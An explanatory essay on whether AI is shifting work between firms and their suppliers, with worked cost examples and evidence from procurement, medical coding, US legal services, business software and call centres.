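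Other reports suggest that use is still cautious. Companies interviewed by the consulting firm BCG for *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* reported improvements in their own efficiency more often than a wider choice of suppliers or better negotiated terms. Pactum's *How Enterprise Procurement Leaders Are Putting AI to Work* describes the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize USA as carrying out routine negotiations autonomously, but a director at the group calls the work a pilot with selected suppliers. In *From Automation to Autonomy*, an analyst's overview, Romano (2026) finds that people still choose the suppliers and handle high-value exceptions.

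These reports suggest that agents are starting to reduce the staff time that goes into G, at least for simple purchases. None of them shows a company outsourcing an activity, or bringing one back in-house, because of agents.

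## AI that makes in-house work cheaper or replaces the supplier

A hospital that outsources its medical coding has to write a manual, choose an accuracy measure and audit a sample of records. Software needs much the same things to do the coding. The manual can serve as its instructions, the accuracy measure as its test, and the audited records as examples to learn from. So the codifiability that made it possible to outsource the work also makes it easier to replace the coding company with software.

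Talamàs notes in a presentation for the World Bank that AI can also automate mental work that is not codifiable, so skills that nobody has written down may not protect the coding company either.

### Three ways to replace a supplier

If AI makes coding cheaper, a hospital can switch to a cheaper coding company that uses AI, buy software instead of the service, or do the work itself with a tool it builds on a rented AI model. The table compares these options with the hospital's current supplier, using invented costs in dollars per record.

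| | Paid to a coding company | Paid for software or AI | Hospital's own cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present coding company** | 12 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| **Cheaper coding company that uses AI** | 7 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| **Ready-made coding software** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **The hospital's own AI tool** | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The current coding company loses its client under all three alternatives, but if the hospital switches to the cheaper company, the work stays outside the hospital. A fall in a supplier's revenue or staff is therefore poor evidence that work has moved back into firms. Small differences in cost can also change the choice. If checking the software's output cost $2 more per record, ready-made software would go from the cheapest of the three alternatives to the most expensive.

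Buying software is the hardest case to classify. The hospital still pays an outside firm, but its own staff run the software, check the codes and deal with the mistakes, so the coding is in-house work with a purchased input. If the software company delivered finished codes and corrected its own errors, it would be a coding supplier, even if it employed few coders.

### Garicano on the advantage of specialists

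The economist Luis Garicano gives a general reason to expect work to return to firms. His earlier research explained organisations by the scarcity of expert knowledge, which was limited by experts' time. On his web page *ai research and policy*, he writes that AI is moving the cost of using specialised knowledge towards zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, he argues in his 2026 Brookings Institution paper, *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization*, that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift production towards their clients.

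That advantage comes from keeping experts busy. Suppose a hospital needs an expert in transplant billing for 150 hours a year. Employing one costs $150,000 a year for 1,500 hours of work. If the hospital has no other use for the expert, each of the 150 hours costs it $1,000. A specialist firm with ten such clients can use all 1,500 hours, so each costs it only $100. But if the hospital can pay by use for an AI model with the same expertise, it no longer pays for idle time, and the specialist firm loses this advantage.

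In *Will AI End Centuries of "Specialisation"?*, a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* carried in Arabic, Keynes (2026) gives Garicano's condition for such a reversal. AI would have to make complex specialities so easy to use that doing the work in-house costs less than coordinating with outside experts. Keynes's example is an economics columnist who builds her own website instead of hiring a freelance engineer. In the inequality p + G < c + K, the columnist avoids the engineer's fee (p) and the trouble of explaining what she wants (G).

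Historically, work has mostly become more specialised. Keynes describes research on British court records which found that watchmaking was a single trade in 1550 but had split into dozens 200 years later. The research also found that specialisation increased as markets grew. In a Swedish study she cites, occupations that owed a lot to the division of labour made up about 60% of employment between 1990 and 2019. Garicano himself says that a reversal of this trend would be unprecedented.

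According to Keynes, about 17% of work-related messages in OpenAI's data concern tasks that belong to occupations other than the user's, an early sign that people are doing such work themselves. This is weak evidence about spending on freelancers and contractors, though, because many of these users would never have hired anyone.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) uses a model of a job with two tasks to explain why AI may leave some jobs largely intact. If the tasks separate easily, AI can take over one and the job becomes narrower. If they don't, AI helps the worker do the job but does not replace them. Notes on a talk by Garicano at Princeton list three things that can hold tasks together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured jointly. The example is radiology, which is hiring at record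 levels despite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning that AI would displace radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

Similar links make part of a job hard to outsource, so the work firms have already sent to suppliers was probably easy to separate from the rest. That would make suppliers of codified services more exposed to AI than their clients' remaining staff.

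### Americans who represent themselves in court

The most detailed evidence on replacing specialists comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of American legal services. All three authors work for micro1, which produces three of the legal-AI benchmarks they cite, but their results on courts, employment and law-firm revenue do not depend on those benchmarks.

They start with individuals, who can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or drop the claim. If *v* is the value of winning, the three options are worth

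- **π<sub>L</sub>*v* − p<sub>c</sub>** with a lawyer
- **π<sub>S</sub>*v* − (1 − *a*)*d*** without one
- **0** if the person drops the claim.

Here π<sub>L</sub> and π<sub>S</sub> are the chances of winning with and without a lawyer, p<sub>c</sub> is the lawyer's fee, *d* is the cost of drafting the documents oneself, and *a* is the share of that cost that AI removes.

Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person acting alone wins 30% of the time and spends $3,000 worth of effort on drafting. Self-representation is then the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and about $23,300. If AI halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $5,000 and about $28,300. Lawyers lose the claims between $23,300 and $28,300, but without AI people would have dropped the claims between $5,000 and $10,000. Self-representation can therefore rise by more than lawyers'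 work falls.

In federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the share with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. To allow for changes in the courts themselves, Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts:

**effect = change in non-prisoner share − change in prisoner share**

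By fiscal 2025, the non-prisoner share had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoner share. The gap had already been changing slowly before 2022, and adjusting for this trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group. About 90% of their petitions already involve someone without a lawyer, so that share has little room to rise, and part of the 6.6 points comes from a fall in it. But the differences between types of case support the explanation that AI made drafting cheaper. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% to 38% in civil rights cases, where people have to write their own complaint. It rose by only 2.5 points in contract cases and fell in social security appeals, where representatives work for capped fees. California's small-claims courts, which use a short standard form, had no rise in filings.

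There is no clear sign that people have replaced paid lawyers on a large scale. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party rose from 22,234 to 41,377, but those without one also rose, from 169,308 to 205,232. Households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services was 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025. Most of that gap had opened by 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI probably didn't cause it.

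### Companies have not clearly moved legal work in-house

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal-services industry, mostly for companies that would otherwise hire law firms. This share rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but only to 29.0% by 2024. Sectors where more businesses used AI did not hire in-house lawyers faster than other sectors.

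Employment is an awkward measure of where the work is done, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If AI lets 10 in-house lawyers do the work of 12, the company can take back work from its law firm without hiring anyone. Law firms' revenue from business customers should fall if companies buy less. Adjusted for inflation, it was 2.0% above its earlier trend in 2024 and 5.5% above it in 2025. Companies may have brought some kinds of work in-house while buying more of others, but there is no sign of a general withdrawal from law firms.

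The employment data also stop in 2024, and AI has become much better at legal work since then. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests whole legal tasks, the best model met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. In a separate run, the best ordinary model met about 83% of the individual requirements.

The difference between those last two figures matters for the make-or-buy decision. Suppose a contract review has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole review right only 36% of the time. A company without its own lawyers would not know which reviews to trust, so it may still need a law firm. A company that already employs lawyers can have them find the mistakes, so it is better placed to bring the work in-house.

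### Why expensive law firms can charge more as work leaves

The third part of Zhang and colleagues' study concerns work that companies continue to buy. A company can keep its most important cases with an expensive law firm and send the rest to a cheaper one without changing which work it does in-house.

In their model, the client first decides whether lawyers may use AI on a case. AI brings a benefit, *b*, but its expected harm is a fraction, *ρ*, of the value at stake, *v*. The client allows it if

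**b ≥ ρ*v***

If using AI brings a benefit of $2,000 and the expected harm is 1% of a case's value, the client allows AI on cases worth up to $200,000. When the cheaper firm adopts AI, it becomes more attractive for these cases. Neither firm can use AI on cases worth more than that.

As in the earlier pricing example, the expensive firm can then charge more because most of its price-sensitive work has gone. Raising its hourly price by $1 earns it $1 more on every hour it still sells but loses it the whole markup on every hour that goes elsewhere, so a higher price becomes profitable once fewer hours would leave.

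This result holds only if the cases that allow AI are the more price-sensitive ones, which Zhang and colleagues assume but have not tested. It is also less certain if the expensive firm adopts AI itself, because lower costs on those cases favour a lower price while better service favours a higher one.

An expensive firm's average hourly rate can rise even if it doesn't change its prices. Suppose it sells equal hours of difficult work at $1,200 and routine work at $700, for an average of $950. If it loses three quarters of the routine work, the average rises to $1,100.

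The American legal market in 2025 looked broadly like the model. Revenue at the 100 largest law firms rose by 13.0%. At the 50 of them for which Thomson Reuters had data, billable hours rose by 0.1% and hourly rates by about 9%. Midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of the year. The top firms' standard rates exceeded $1,000 an hour, compared with about $600 at other firms. Thomson Reuters describes companies moving routine and moderately complex work to cheaper firms.

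These figures don't show whether expensive firms raised their prices for the same work or kept more of the expensive work. They also don't show that AI was responsible, since companies were already dividing their legal work among more and less expensive firms before generative AI. By 2025, large firms' hours in tax and patent work, where AI models score well, were 4–15% below their 2019 level, but much of the gap between specialities had appeared by 2022.

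Cheaper law firms seem keener on AI. Among 41 firms with financial data, those rated highest for AI integration by their junior lawyers earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million for the lowest-rated group. This fits the idea that firms have more reason to cut costs when their clients can easily leave, although the ratings do not measure how much the firms use AI.

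### Building software instead of buying it

In early 2026, many investors expected AI to let companies write their own business software and cancel their subscriptions. Commentators called this fear the "SaaSocalypse", after "software as a service". The S&P Software & Services index fell by about 25% in the first quarter. Klotz (2026) argues in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that the fear is overstated for most business applications.

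One reason is that writing a program usually costs less than running, maintaining and improving it, which by a common rule of thumb accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system costs $300,000 to write and $700,000 to run. If AI reduces the first cost by 80% and the second by 20%, the total falls from $1,000,000 to $620,000. A vendor that spreads its costs over 50 hospitals could still charge less. Vendors can also use the same AI tools, although Klotz expects them to spend most of the saving on new features instead of lowering prices.

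Klotz considers seven factors: cost, competitive advantage, how specific the software is to the firm, dependence on a vendor, speed, quality and compliance, and the firm's own ability to develop software. Their balance depends on the application:

| Type of application | Examples | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple utilities** | Internal tools, reporting dashboards | Strong shift towards building |
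| **Custom applications that set the firm apart** | Customer-facing features, proprietary analytics | Strong shift towards building |
| **Regulated standard applications** | Health-record systems, financial reporting | Buying remains best |
| **Critical core systems** | Core banking, main planning software | Buying remains best |

A hospital would therefore build its own dashboard of coding backlogs but keep buying its record system. It could also build small extensions to that system, which Klotz thinks is more likely than replacing whole products.

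Of these obstacles, compliance will probably last the longest. Klotz's account of what coding agents cannot do describes early 2026, and those limits are changing quickly. But if a hospital builds its own billing software and the software breaks the law, the hospital is responsible, and the makers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code their tools write. Better models would make such failures rarer, but the hospital would still be responsible for them.

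Klotz also argues that building with AI is no longer purely in-house production. The firm owns the code and decides what it should do, but pays an outside AI company for each use of the model that writes it. That company may see the firm's source code and business rules, and its models change often. Klotz calls this a hybrid of market and hierarchy, in Williamson's terms. The risk of hold-up seems smaller than with ordinary business software, because the firm can take its code to another AI provider. It can also run an open model on its own computers, though the quality is usually somewhat lower.

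The label may exaggerate the change. Firms have long written software in-house on rented cloud computers, and Klotz accepts that depending on AI may come to seem just as ordinary. Under the property-rights theory, ownership of the finished code would matter more, and by that test the work has come in-house.

The article contains no data on companies' decisions, and the fall in share prices reflects only what investors expected. The nearest evidence it cites is a study of more than 129,000 public software projects on GitHub, 16–23% of which had adopted AI coding agents within months of their release. The study is about how people write software and doesn't show whether they have stopped buying it.

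### Call centres

Call centres are a large industry built on work that firms could codify and send elsewhere. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, describe how customer-service workers once had to understand the products they supported, but now read scripted answers from a computer. Standardising the job makes workers easier to replace, which can lower their wages even as productivity rises. Their model covers wages and not firm boundaries, but if a newcomer can follow a script, so can an outside supplier and often a chatbot.

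Whether a chatbot replaces people depends partly on what they earn. Suppose a chatbot can handle a call for $2, including the cost of correcting its mistakes. It saves money where a human agent costs $5 a call, but not where one costs $1.50. AI could then replace agents in rich countries first, while companies that still want people to answer the phone move those calls to cheaper places. A call script makes the work easier to automate, but if it also holds down wages, automation saves less.

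Job losses at a call centre would not show that the work had moved back in-house. Suppose a bank pays a call-centre company to answer a million calls a year, and chatbots take over half of them. If the call-centre company runs the chatbots, it may need half as many agents, but the bank still outsources every call. If the bank buys the chatbots and manages them itself, half of the work has come in-house. Employment at the call centre falls by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher would need to know who runs the chatbots and who deals with the calls they get wrong.

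AI may not have replaced many suppliers yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on the labour market so far appeared small and mixed. The paper's evidence mostly runs up to June 2026.
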